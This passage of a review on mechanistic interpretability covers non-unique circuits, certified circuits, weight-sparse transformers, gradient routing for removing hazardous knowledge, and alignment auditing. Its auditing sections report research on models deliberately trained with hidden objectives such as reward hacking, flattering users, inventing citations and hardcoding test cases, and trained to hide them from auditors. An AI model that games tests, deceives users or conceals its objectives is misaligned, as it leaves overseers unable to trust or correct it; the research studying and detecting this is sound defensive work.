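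Removing the three edges from the discovered circuits cut their average accuracy to 52.3%. When Chen and colleagues barred the search from using them, it found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%. They nevertheless argue that no component is indispensable, and offer two kinds of evidence. The first comes from removing core edges from the otherwise intact model:

| Core edges removed | IOI accuracy |
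|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

The model can lose any one of the three edges, but it needs at least two. Removing edges one at a time misses this, just as it would miss both copies in the OR network. The table therefore supports the narrow claim about individual edges but contradicts the broader idea that the model has no essential core.

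The size of the drop is puzzling. The three edges form one chain, so removing any one breaks it, and removing a second should make no further difference to the chain. Removing the last two edges affects only the connections of a single head, yet in the 2022 study, ablating all three name movers barely narrowed the gap between the names. An accuracy of 31% means the model now usually prefers the wrong name. The 2022 study replaced activations with averages and this one uses zeros, which may explain part of the difference, but the result needs replication.

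The second kind of evidence comes from splitting the task by sentence template. For each of the two templates, the search found sparse, accurate circuits that used none of the three edges. But each half is easier than the full task, because in one template the right answer is always the first name mentioned, and in the other it is always the second. A circuit could succeed on either half by position alone, without detecting which name occurs twice. The split is therefore weak evidence that the full task doesn't need the core.

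### What a circuit has to reproduce

The test for all these circuits was loose, since they only needed to score one name above another. Chen and colleagues also ran Edge Pruning with a stricter target, the model's full probability distribution over the next token. The table compares the two targets on IOI and on a task in which the model completes the documentation of a Python function. Overlap is again the number of shared edges divided by the number that appear in either circuit.

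| Task | Target | Lowest overlap of two runs | Edges in every run | Average edges | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Right answer | 0.064 | 35 | 320 | 98.7% |
| IOI | Full distribution | 0.340 | 226 | 499 | 97.0% |
| Python | Right answer | 0.109 | 329 | 1,749 | 99.8% |
| Python | Full distribution | 0.344 | 1,570 | 3,428 | 88.3% |

The stricter target produced larger circuits, but size alone does not explain the overlap, because two random sets of 499 edges would overlap by less than 1%.

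Chen and colleagues consider this stability superficial because, in their view, the search now keeps edges that preserve the overall output but have little to do with the task. This may be true of some edges. The result could also mean that choosing between two names is too weak a test to identify what the model does, and that a more demanding test rules out false candidates, as the interventions did in the OR network. Even so, the least similar pair of IOI circuits shared only a third of their edges, so the stricter target reduces the ambiguity but doesn't remove it.

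Arbitrary choices also affect which circuit a method finds. ACDC has to examine the heads of a layer in some order, and no order is more correct than another. When Chen and colleagues varied the order on IOI, only 174 of the 608 edges found in at least one run were found in every run. EAP found different circuits when they changed the names in the sentences.

They also offer a theoretical argument that low-overlap circuits should be common. It assumes that each edge makes a fixed contribution to the model's outputs on the test prompts, so that a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions. Suppose a test records D output numbers, each contribution is at most B in size, and we ignore differences smaller than δ. The effects of circuits with n edges then fall into at most

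K = (⌈2nB/δ⌉ + 1)ᴰ

distinguishable groups. If there are more circuits than groups, at least two circuits must have nearly the same effect. With enough circuits per group, some such pair must also have few edges in common.

This argument applies only to small tests. The proof uses a simplified graph with one edge for each head or MLP block, which gives 156 edges in GPT-2 small and at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. K is at least 2ᴰ, so the counting only works for tests that record fewer than 156 numbers, or fewer than 78 sentences with two names to score in each. A more serious problem is that the counting only shows that two circuits agree with each other, and both could be wrong. The theorem separately assumes that they also agree with the full model, so the case against a unique circuit depends on the experiments.

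### Different edges for the same copying task

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, find similar variety but draw a different conclusion, although the two papers share an author, Jingcheng Niu. They used a copying task with random words. After a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C", the model has to predict D. They kept this rule fixed and varied how common the words were in the model's training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, producing 75 circuits.

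The circuits showed only slight signs of specialising by band. In every model, two circuits for the same band overlapped more than two circuits for different bands, but the difference was small (0.385 against 0.366 in the largest model). Circuits for the same band also varied widely, and in the largest model only 21% to 27% of the edges found for a band appeared in all three runs. Yet a circuit from one run was practically as accurate on another run's test data as on its own.

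The researchers then tested whether the edges found for only one band do anything specific to that band. They started with the edges common to all five conditions, added the edges found for only one band, and measured the gain in accuracy. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 0.756 on the edges' own band and by 0.733 on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by only 0.010. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the edges' own band, so edges that ACDC found only for rare words help almost as much with common ones.

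Every model kept a small advantage on the home band, but it was no longer significant when averages or zeros replaced the missing activations instead of activations from corrupted prompts. These ablations also badly damaged the larger models' circuits, so they are weak evidence that the advantage is an artefact.

The paper's shared core consists of the edges that appear in at least three of the five conditions. In the four models above 70 million parameters, this core recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' accuracy. The edges common to all five conditions recovered 71% in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest.

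A majority core would also work if a model had two redundant routes, so its success doesn't prove that the model has only one. Suppose five searches of the OR network return A, A, B, A and B. No node appears in all five results, but the majority node, A, computes the output perfectly.

The contents of the core are better evidence. Transformers usually copy sequences in two steps. Some heads record at each position which token came before it. Later heads, called induction heads, use this record to find where the current token occurred earlier and copy the token that followed. In the largest Pythia model, all 25 heads with the attention pattern of induction heads had edges in the strict core. The band-specific edges belonged disproportionately to heads that spread their attention widely or attend to the first token of the text, and neither pattern helps to find the token to copy.

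Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped the residual-stream vector at the final token between prompts from different bands. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the inserted vector at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in three of the five models the reported layer is the last one, where the vector already contains the answer, as in the study of epilepsy definitions.

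A smaller study of subject–verb agreement again found circuits that had different edges but were broadly interchangeable in function. Here the majority cores matched the full circuits' accuracy on average in all five models.

### A control with two known rules

To check that the tests could detect different mechanisms, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The prompt's first token determines which rule applies. Under one rule, the model must find a word's earlier occurrence in the prompt and copy the word that followed it, and under the other it must ignore the rest of the prompt and look the word up in a memorised table.

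Seven models learned both rules. Ablations done before the circuit search confirmed that six of them used separate parts for the two rules. Destroying the attention heads in the last three layers harmed only copying, while destroying the MLP blocks there harmed only the memorised answers. In these six models, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 on average, and circuits for different rules by 0.211. Adding edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

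The control shows that the tests can detect when two conditions depend on different parts, which makes it more credible that Pythia uses the same parts for frequent and rare words. But the control's two rules also require different answers, so it doesn't show that the tests would detect two mechanisms that compute the same answers differently. For example, both nodes in the OR network would pass every transfer test.

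### Different mechanisms or samples of one

Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three possible reasons for finding different circuits for the same behaviour. The search may be unstable, so that the edges it keeps depend on chance. Several subgraphs may be equally good minimal descriptions of one computation. Or the model may contain several independent routes. They consider the first two explanations well supported and the third only compatible with their results, and suggest testing the third by ablating several circuits together.

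The way ACDC works makes the first two plausible. If a model needs only one of two edges, removing either makes the other necessary, so a tiny difference in measured importance can determine which edge ACDC keeps. In a separate ranking by gradients, most of the band-specific edges were near or below the cut-off for a circuit of that size, while the edges of the strict core were well above it.

The ablations provide some evidence on the third possibility. Removing the circuit's edges cut accuracy to exactly 0% for 69 of the 75 copying circuits, and left at most one correct answer in 225 for the other six. If a complete second route had existed outside the circuit, copying should have survived, as the output does in the OR network when we delete A. The similar failure in GPT-2 after the removal of one IOI circuit also suggests that there was no complete second route. These results make two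 complete, separate copies unlikely, but they do not exclude redundancy, because heavy ablation can also disrupt routes that would otherwise work.

Chen and colleagues test each circuit while every other edge carries zeros, a state that never occurs in normal use. This shows what a subgraph can do alone, which may differ from what its parts do in the intact model. The three-edge chain, which appears to count names, is a likely example of this difference. The experiments therefore do not establish the paper's claim that its circuits, unlike the backup heads of earlier studies, are all active when the model runs normally.

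The answer also depends on whether circuits are compared by their components or by their edges. Many researchers keep all the outputs of every component in a circuit, even if the search selected only one of its edges. This makes incomplete circuits look nearly complete. The strict core of the largest Pythia model was 85 percentage points more accurate when scored this way than when the researchers kept only the core's own edges. Two circuits can thus seem equivalent when compared by components, even though their edges differ. Components shared between circuits may also work differently in each. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work on IOI in which a name mover kept its role but carried different internal signals for different sentence templates.

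For copying, the evidence favours the view that the different circuits are samples of one mechanism. The known two-step computation recurs in their shared core, and most of the edges that vary between them contribute little. The IOI results are harder to interpret because accuracy at choosing between two names is weak evidence of how a circuit works. A direct test would compare the intermediate steps, for example by checking whether the same change to an internal signal has the same effect in both circuits and in the full model.

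### Four notions of minimality

If many circuits pass a test, one response is to demand more of them. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four increasingly strict notions of minimality. They illustrate them with a network of six nodes that combines its nodes by XOR, written ⊕. With inputs x₁ and x₂, the nodes are

v₁ = x₂,  v₂ = v₃ = x₁,  v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂,  v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

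Equal values cancel, so the output is x₂. A faithful circuit must output x₂ for every input.

| Notion | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing some node breaks it | v₁ to v₅ |
| Locally minimal | removing any single node breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | removing any set of nodes breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | no faithful circuit has fewer nodes | v₁ |

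The second example shows why testing one node at a time is not enough. Removing any one of v₁, v₂ and v₃ breaks the circuit, but removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which is faithful on its own. Subset-minimality excludes such cases but still permits five circuits here: v₁ alone, and each pair of v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅. Only the strictest notion gives a unique answer here, and even that notion allows two circuits in the OR network, which both have the smallest size.

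Searching for the smallest circuit by brute force quickly becomes impractical. A greedy search, which tries to remove each element once, takes much less computation. Hadad and colleagues prove that the greedy search finds a subset-minimal circuit if the test of faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding elements to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The test is not monotonic for the XOR network, where v₁ alone is faithful but v₁ and v₂ together are not.

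In GPT-2, too, adding edges to a working circuit seems able to break it. Chen and colleagues found an accurate circuit for each of two IOI templates without using the three core edges. The full model minus those three edges contains both circuits, but its accuracy on the two templates together is only 31.2%, so at least one circuit must stop working when the other edges are added back. Under this test, a greedy search of GPT-2 is not guaranteed to find even a subset-minimal circuit, meaning one that contains no smaller working circuit.

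### Certified circuits

Hadad and colleagues also address the problem that a circuit might match the model on the tested inputs but not on slightly different ones. They join the network and a copy of the circuit to the same input, then use a verifier, a program that proves bounds on a network's output, to show that

‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ

for every z within a small distance of the chosen images. Here f_G is the full network, f_C is the circuit, and δ is the permitted difference. They applied this to small image classifiers and compared the results with circuits that had passed the same test only on sampled images. Sizes are in neurons for MNIST and in convolutional filters for the other data sets.

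| Images | Size, sampled | Size, verified | Sampled circuits that hold everywhere | Time, sampled | Time, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST (digits) | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (runways) | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

All verified circuits hold throughout the region by construction, and they are only slightly larger than the sampled ones. Most of the sampled circuits fail somewhere close to the images they had matched.

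A second certificate covers ablation. It requires the circuit's output to stay close to the model's for all values that the activations outside the circuit could take on inputs from a given region, instead of fixing those activations at zero or an average. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits that Hadad and colleagues found with zeros or averages met this standard, depending on the data set.

This requirement resolves the ambiguity in the OR network. If the circuit is A alone, B may be 1 while X is 0, and the output is then wrong. B alone fails in the same way, so only the pair passes. As with the interventions on single nodes, the stricter test selects the larger circuit.

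Hadad and colleagues prove that the two certificates together make faithfulness monotonic, which makes the greedy search reliable, if two conditions hold. The region used for ablation must include the region of inputs, and some single input must be able to produce any mixture of activations from different inputs. Redundancy violates the second condition. In the OR network, A and B are always equal, so no input produces A = 1 and B = 0. The proof doesn't cover networks with exact copies, so the greedy search might work in some of them but isn't guaranteed to.

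A certificate guarantees that a circuit matches the model within a stated region, but it doesn't show that the circuit is unique, since two different circuits can both be certified. The regions are small neighbourhoods of particular images, and each batch has a separate circuit, so the guarantee doesn't extend to a behaviour in general.

Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models. For language models, Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running the search at least three times and keeping the edges that most runs select. This separates stable edges from accidental ones but proves nothing about inputs outside the test. It also takes a lot of compute, about 736 GPU-hours for their 75 copying circuits, or almost ten per circuit.

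## Training models so that functions stay in one place

The methods described so far search a trained network for the place where a function is carried out. Developers who control the training can instead try to confine the function to one place, so that they no longer have to assume locality. BagNet did this for positions in an image by using small receptive fields. Two newer techniques do it for parts of a language model. Weight-sparse training limits how many connections a model can have, and gradient routing limits which weights a given text can change.

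### Transformers with mostly zero weights

In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. They gradually lowered the number of nonzero entries until only about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron then reads from and writes to only a few entries of the residual stream, so spreading one concept over many neurons would use up scarce connections.

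The researchers wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a given loss with all other nodes fixed at their average activation over the training data. A node is a single neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one entry of the residual stream as a block reads or writes it. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

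At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Size here mainly means the number of edges, which somewhat favours sparse models because a dense model has nearly every possible edge between the chosen nodes. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reports a replication on simple English sentences that counted nodes instead. The sparse models still had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, but on the third only two of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin.

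Gao and colleagues also ran the reverse test. Ablating only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance, although the rest of the model was intact.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP block, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

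Another circuit decides whether a list is nested and needs two closing brackets. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding tokens, and a later head treats a high average as a sign of nesting. This account implies that a very long list should dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did, even in the complete model. This is stronger evidence for the account than a good score on the task, because the failure was predicted from the circuit and had not been used to find it.

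The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply dense matrices. The largest models that remain interpretable have tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and Barez and colleagues still describe going beyond that as a challenge in their November 2026 review.

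### Circuits that the pruning creates

A model with few connections can still yield a misleading circuit. Drori invented a nonsense task: continuing a sentence about a man with "is" and one about a woman with "when". Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The real task, choosing between "he" and "she", took about 10 nodes. It is a little reassuring that the nonsense task needed more nodes, but pruning had evidently assembled a behaviour that the model had no reason to learn.

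A second experiment used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". In every sentence used for pruning, the two people had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by outputting the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. Drori ran the search 100 times and kept the 77 circuits that did well. When both names had the same gender, many of these circuits failed almost completely, while the full model was right 81% of the time.

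Individual nodes also changed roles. One node detected questions in a pruned circuit, but in the intact model its activation at the end of a sentence did not distinguish questions from statements. Drori blames the pruning, not the sparse training. The experiments replaced activations with zeros, which usually gave smaller circuits than replacing them with averages, but Drori suspects that averages would have been more faithful.

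Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study individual weights without choosing a task. They remove one MLP weight at a time, find the tokens where the model's predictions change most, and have a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. They then test the rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applies. For a good rule, this recovers at least 75% of the lost performance, while restoring the weight everywhere else recovers at most 25%. The rule must also apply to no more than half of all tokens and work on new text.

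| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 0.4% |

Sparse training thus makes single weights much easier to understand, but most of the surviving weights still have no reliable short description.

### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, control what each part of the model learns from without changing the number of connections. During training, a network makes a prediction in a forward pass, and a backward pass then computes how each weight should change. Gradient routing multiplies parts of the backward pass by a mask that depends on the data, so an example does not change the weights where its mask is zero.

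In one experiment, the researchers routed the learning signal for the token "California" to a single entry of the residual stream. After training, the same entry was associated with "Oregon", "Sacramento" and other related tokens that they had not routed. They call this absorption and propose a three-step explanation. Routing some examples creates useful features in the chosen place. Those features then reduce the error on similar, unrouted examples. This leaves little error from which the rest of the network could learn the same features.

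Absorption matters because developers can delete unwanted data only if they have identified it. In a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, Cloud and colleagues tried to remove knowledge of stories that mention trees or forests. When they had labelled only some of these stories, routing followed by ablation removed more of this knowledge than filtering out the labelled stories did, but it somewhat worsened performance on other stories.

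Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, apply a refined version called selective gradient masking to biology. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. The training rules were:

| Text | Forward pass | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled biology | uses all weights | reserved weights only |
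| Labelled as something else | reserved weights set to zero | all other weights |
| Unlabelled | uses all weights | all weights |

After training, the developers set the reserved weights to zero. At any given loss on other subjects, the resulting model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered data. General performance fell about as much as if they had used 5% less compute.

To measure robustness to missed labels, the researchers trained smaller models on English and Spanish stories and tried to remove Spanish. In a model with 64 million parameters, they left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After ablation, the model performed as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so about 0.7% of the information had leaked into the remaining weights. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and fell as models grew from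 8 to 64 million parameters.

### Removable modules at larger scale

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add a small extra MLP module for each sensitive subject to every MLP block. Their method, GRAM, switches on a subject's module when the model trains on that subject. Afterwards, a developer can keep the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and remove it for everyone else. The researchers measure what remains with a compute ratio:

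CR = (training steps the baseline needs to reach the model's loss) / (all training steps of the baseline)

The baseline is an ordinary model trained on all the data. A ratio of 1 means that the model is as capable as the baseline, and 0.6 means that it does as well as the baseline did after 60% of its training.

In a test on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on the topics it was supposed to keep, and models trained on filtered data scored 0.96. On one removed topic, GRAM scored 0.61 and filtering scored 0.65. Both methods left a good deal of ability on that topic because stories on different topics share most of their language.

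Routing outperformed filtering when labels were missing. The researchers left half the training data unlabelled for models with 800 million parameters that trained on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code. The removed subjects then scored lower with GRAM (0.60) than with filtering (0.85). GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, although the researchers trained the models of 2 billion and above only once. Anthropic, which took part in the work, says it has not applied GRAM to any of its production models.

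These methods have to start from an untrained model. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, try to move knowledge that a model already has. They use mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many MLP blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Their method, REX, has three main steps:

1. It finds the experts that the router uses more for hazardous text than for general text, copies them, and weakens the originals.
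2. It continues training. Hazardous text changes only the copies, and general text changes only the original experts, with the copies switched off. Extra loss terms teach the router to send hazardous text to the copies.
3. It deletes the copies and briefly applies RMU, an older unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal vectors on hazardous text.

Jin and colleagues tested REX on three open models, including Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which at 35 billion parameters is the largest model the approach is known to have been used on. Deleting the copies in that model lowered accuracy on a test of hazardous biology by 48.4 percentage points and changed a general knowledge score by less than 3 points.

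After further fine-tuning on 250 million tokens, accuracy on the biology test rose from 32.4% to 42.8% with REX and from 44.1% to 78.3% with RMU alone, close to the original model's 83.2%. But REX's procedure reattaches the copies during this fine-tuning and removes them afterwards, so they can absorb hazardous knowledge as it returns. Someone who downloads only the public model would fine-tune it without them. The comparison is therefore better evidence about a developer's own later training than about a determined attacker.

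### What enforced structure proves

Selective gradient masking guarantees that no text labelled as biology has changed the unreserved weights, but those weights may still contain some biology. The model can learn some biology from articles labelled as medicine, and features learned for one purpose can serve another. In an example from Cloud and colleagues, an autoencoder trained on handwritten examples of only half the digits, such as 0 to 4, produced codes that could also be used to reconstruct the digits it had never seen.

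They then built an autoencoder that passed a real test of confinement. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the encoding and 5 to 9 to the other, and added a penalty on large activations. A new decoder given only the second half reconstructed 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. The second probe for "a" and "an" tested confinement in the same way.

The evidence for language models is less direct, consisting mostly of the loss after ablation and the effort needed to relearn the subject. Shilov and colleagues' routed model needed 92 million tokens of biology to catch up with an ordinary model, compared with 13 million for a model treated with RMU. The routed model was about as hard to retrain as a model trained with strict filtering, which is a good result for a safety measure but does not show that no biology is left.

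GRAM doesn't fully enforce confinement even during training. In the 800-million-parameter models, text on a sensitive subject also updated the shared weights half the time, because this improved performance on the subjects to be kept. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some hazardous knowledge stays in the original experts and in parts that REX doesn't change when it moves the knowledge, such as attention. They use RMU to suppress what remains, so the low final scores reflect suppression as well as confinement.

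Access and uniqueness hold somewhat better. Gradually switching on a GRAM module restores the model's performance on that module's subject up to the baseline's level, and the other modules cannot replace it. However, each module reads vectors that the shared network computes, so it supplies what that network lacks and would not work alone. Examining only the virology module would therefore show only part of what the model knows about virology.

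Weight sparsity ensures that the interactions between nodes are sparse, but not that each concept has one node or that only one circuit performs a task, as Gao explains in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. Gao and colleagues report that concepts are still spread over several nodes, especially in harder tasks. In the bracket circuit, a head in the next layer repeated the bracket count, and they removed it by hand to simplify the description. Their circuits also fail a stricter test, in which the supposedly irrelevant nodes take values from random training examples instead of their average values.

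### Whether the results apply to ordinary models

A sparse model shows one way to perform a task, and a dense model may use another. There is some evidence that the two work similarly. The long lists that caused errors in the sparse bracket counter also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. Sparse and dense models also predict largely the same tokens poorly, though two models could do this and still work differently.

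Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two kinds of model directly by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with small translators, called bridges, between their activations before every attention and MLP block. During training, forward passes switched from one model to the other partway through, and the output had to match the dense model's. They then changed a single node in the sparse model from representing a double quotation mark to representing a single one, and translated the change into the dense model. This steeply raised the dense model's probability of writing a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, showed a weaker effect.

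These are two hand-picked cases in four-layer models. The bridges are also a form of sparse autoencoder, so, as with other sparse autoencoders, the structure they reveal may belong to the dictionary rather than the dense model. Successful steering also doesn't prove where the dense model normally keeps the information. Some behaviours are compact without any special training, as Arora and colleagues found for verb agreement in Llama, but researchers have to establish this for each behaviour separately.

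Gradient routing gives even less evidence about ordinary models, because it determines the location that researchers later find. REX starts with an ordinary model, but it weakens some experts, trains copies of them and changes the router. Its success shows that much of the hazardous knowledge can be moved into a few experts, but not how widely that knowledge was spread in the original model.

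## What an audit can conclude from a localized method

An auditor examines a finished model for properties that its users or a regulator should know about, such as a hidden objective or a bias. Most of the tools covered so far analyze one location in the model at a time. How much this limits an auditor depends on whether they want to claim that a property is present, that it is absent, or that it explains something the model did.

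### Presence, absence and cause

To conclude that a property is present, an auditor only needs to be able to read it reliably somewhere in the model. If one latent reliably indicates that a model is flattering its user, that conclusion holds even if twenty other latents carry the same information. A joint or diffuse encoding can prevent the auditor from finding the property, but it doesn't invalidate a correct reading.

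A bad label can mislead an audit. A latent labeled "deception" may also respond to a novel about a con man, since any model that can follow such a novel has to represent deception somehow. Barez and colleagues warn that researchers still need to consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of information in a network.

Claiming that a property is absent also requires access, but in a much stronger form. The auditor has to know that the tool would have revealed the property however the model had encoded it. The evidence for this has to come from other models known to have the property, because if the audited model lacks it, the tool has nothing to detect there. Copies elsewhere in the model don't make the property harder to detect, since one readable copy is enough to reveal it. They matter if the auditor wants to claim that deleting a latent has removed the property, because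 that requires confinement.

"This is why the model did it" is the hardest claim to support. Access shows that the information was available, but the auditor also needs evidence that the model used it. To call it the only reason, the auditor must show uniqueness. The claim that the model would have acted differently without the information requires confinement, at least of the information the model can use. In the OR network with two copies of the input, for example, each copy contributes to the output, but removing only one of them doesn't change it.

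| Claim | Confinement | Access | Uniqueness | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The property is present | no | yes | no | a low rate of false alarms |
| The property is absent | no | yes, for every likely encoding | no | detection rates on models known to have it |
| This is why the model did it | yes, if the model would otherwise have acted differently | yes | yes, if it is the only reason | an intervention |

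### A clean result in numbers

An example with invented figures shows how much a claim that a behaviour is absent can depend on the locality assumption. Suppose 10% of models have a hidden behaviour, and half of these behaviours are spread out. A tool finds 90% of the localized behaviours and 20% of the spread-out ones, and has no false positives.

Of 1,000 models, 100 have a hidden behaviour. The tool misses 5 of the 50 localized behaviours and 40 of the 50 spread-out ones, and it correctly passes the 900 harmless models. A model with a clean result therefore still has a hidden behaviour with probability 45/945, or 4.8%. In general,

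P(hidden | clean) = π(1 − d) / (π(1 − d) + 1 − π)

where π is the prior probability and d is the average detection rate, here 0.55. An auditor who assumes that all hidden behaviours are localized would set d to 0.9 and get 1.1%. The clean result is real evidence in both cases, since it lowers the risk from 10%, but the assumption makes the remaining risk look less than a quarter of its true size.

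The tool is already good at finding localized behaviours, and improving it there would barely reduce the risk. Even if it found all of them, the risk after a clean result would still be 40/940, or 4.3%. Running the same tool again might not help, because it could miss the same behaviours each time. Suppose the auditor instead adds a second tool that finds 60% of behaviours of either kind, and that its misses are independent of the first tool's. The second tool would then miss only 18 of the 45 behaviours the first tool missed, and the risk would fall to 2.0%.

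Presence claims are sensitive instead to the false-alarm rate. If the first tool also raised a false alarm on 2% of harmless models, it would produce 18 false alarms alongside 55 correct ones, so about a quarter of its alarms would be wrong.

### The auditing game

Researchers estimate detection rates with auditing games, in which one group plants a problem in a model and others try to find it without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues ran a game in 2025 with a model whose hidden objective involved reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the scores used to train it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the objective. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) describes SAEs as one source of evidence in such audits, alongside behavioural tests and data analysis.

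Human teams can't replay a game once they know the answer, so Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that play the same game repeatedly. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time. The success rate rose to 42% when many agents worked in parallel and a further process combined their findings. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to winning. One agent, for example, used an interpretability tool to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model.

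The internal evidence thus gave the agent a lead, which it checked against the model's behaviour. Concluding that the objective is present doesn't require the latent to be its only location. The game gives weaker support for concluding that an objective is absent, because it used one planted objective and doesn't separate what SAEs contributed from what the training data revealed. The agents also tended to fixate on early hypotheses, so they could fail regardless of how the model encoded the objective. Anthropic adds that it had developed the agents on the same game, so their success rates may be unrepresentative.

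### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

AuditBench extends the approach to 14 behaviours, including flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety and subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B using either example conversations or documents that describe the behaviour. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. The four combinations for each behaviour give 56 models.

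An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and at the end it made ten guesses and succeeded if at least one was right. Black-box tools use only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box tools read or change its activations. In the scaffolded versions of the black-box tools, a second AI model wrote many varied prompts at once.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
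|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion, without the chat format | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling, in which the model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling, in which the investigator writes the start of the reply | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering, which adds a direction to the activations | 22.3% |

The scaffolded black-box tools did best overall. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points when that training was stronger.

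SAEs made little difference on average, but they helped a lot in one case. Some models were sceptical about AI regulation only when users discussed specific legislation. On one such model, the investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, and in 8 of 16 when it had SAE latents for AI governance and criticism of government as leads. Three other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successes each.

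A failure with the SAE tool has several possible explanations. The tool read the latents of one layer on 50 generic prompts, so a behaviour that needs a particular context might not have shown up. The dictionary was a public release for the original Llama, so it might have had no dedicated latent for a newly trained behaviour. Sometimes the investigator had the evidence and used it poorly. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hardcoding the test cases. The SAE tool returned latents for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator then asked generic questions about puzzles and code.

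Neither AuditBench nor the 2025 game isolates locality as the cause of a miss. Sheshadri and colleagues varied how they trained the behaviours into the models but did not measure how widely each model encoded its behaviour. They warn that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, so their models may be easier to audit than models where a problem emerges more diffusely. The measured rates may therefore be closer to the 90% in the invented example than to the 20%.

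The ranking of tools also depends on how well each one is built. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a different honesty vector, applied in a different way, raised the success rate on the document-trained models to between 83% and 91%. That is about as good as scaffolded text completion on those models, so the low score for honesty steering in the table is weak evidence about white-box methods in general.

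### Claims about why a model acted

Auditors also use internal evidence to explain particular actions. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this evidence helps an AI agent predict which changes to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. The tests used naturally occurring behaviours rather than planted ones.

Gemma-3-27B read a script containing the function randomNum(max, min) and, in 26 of 30 responses, gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. The names "max" and "min" caused this mistake, which appeared in only 1 of 30 responses after the parameters were renamed "a" and "b".

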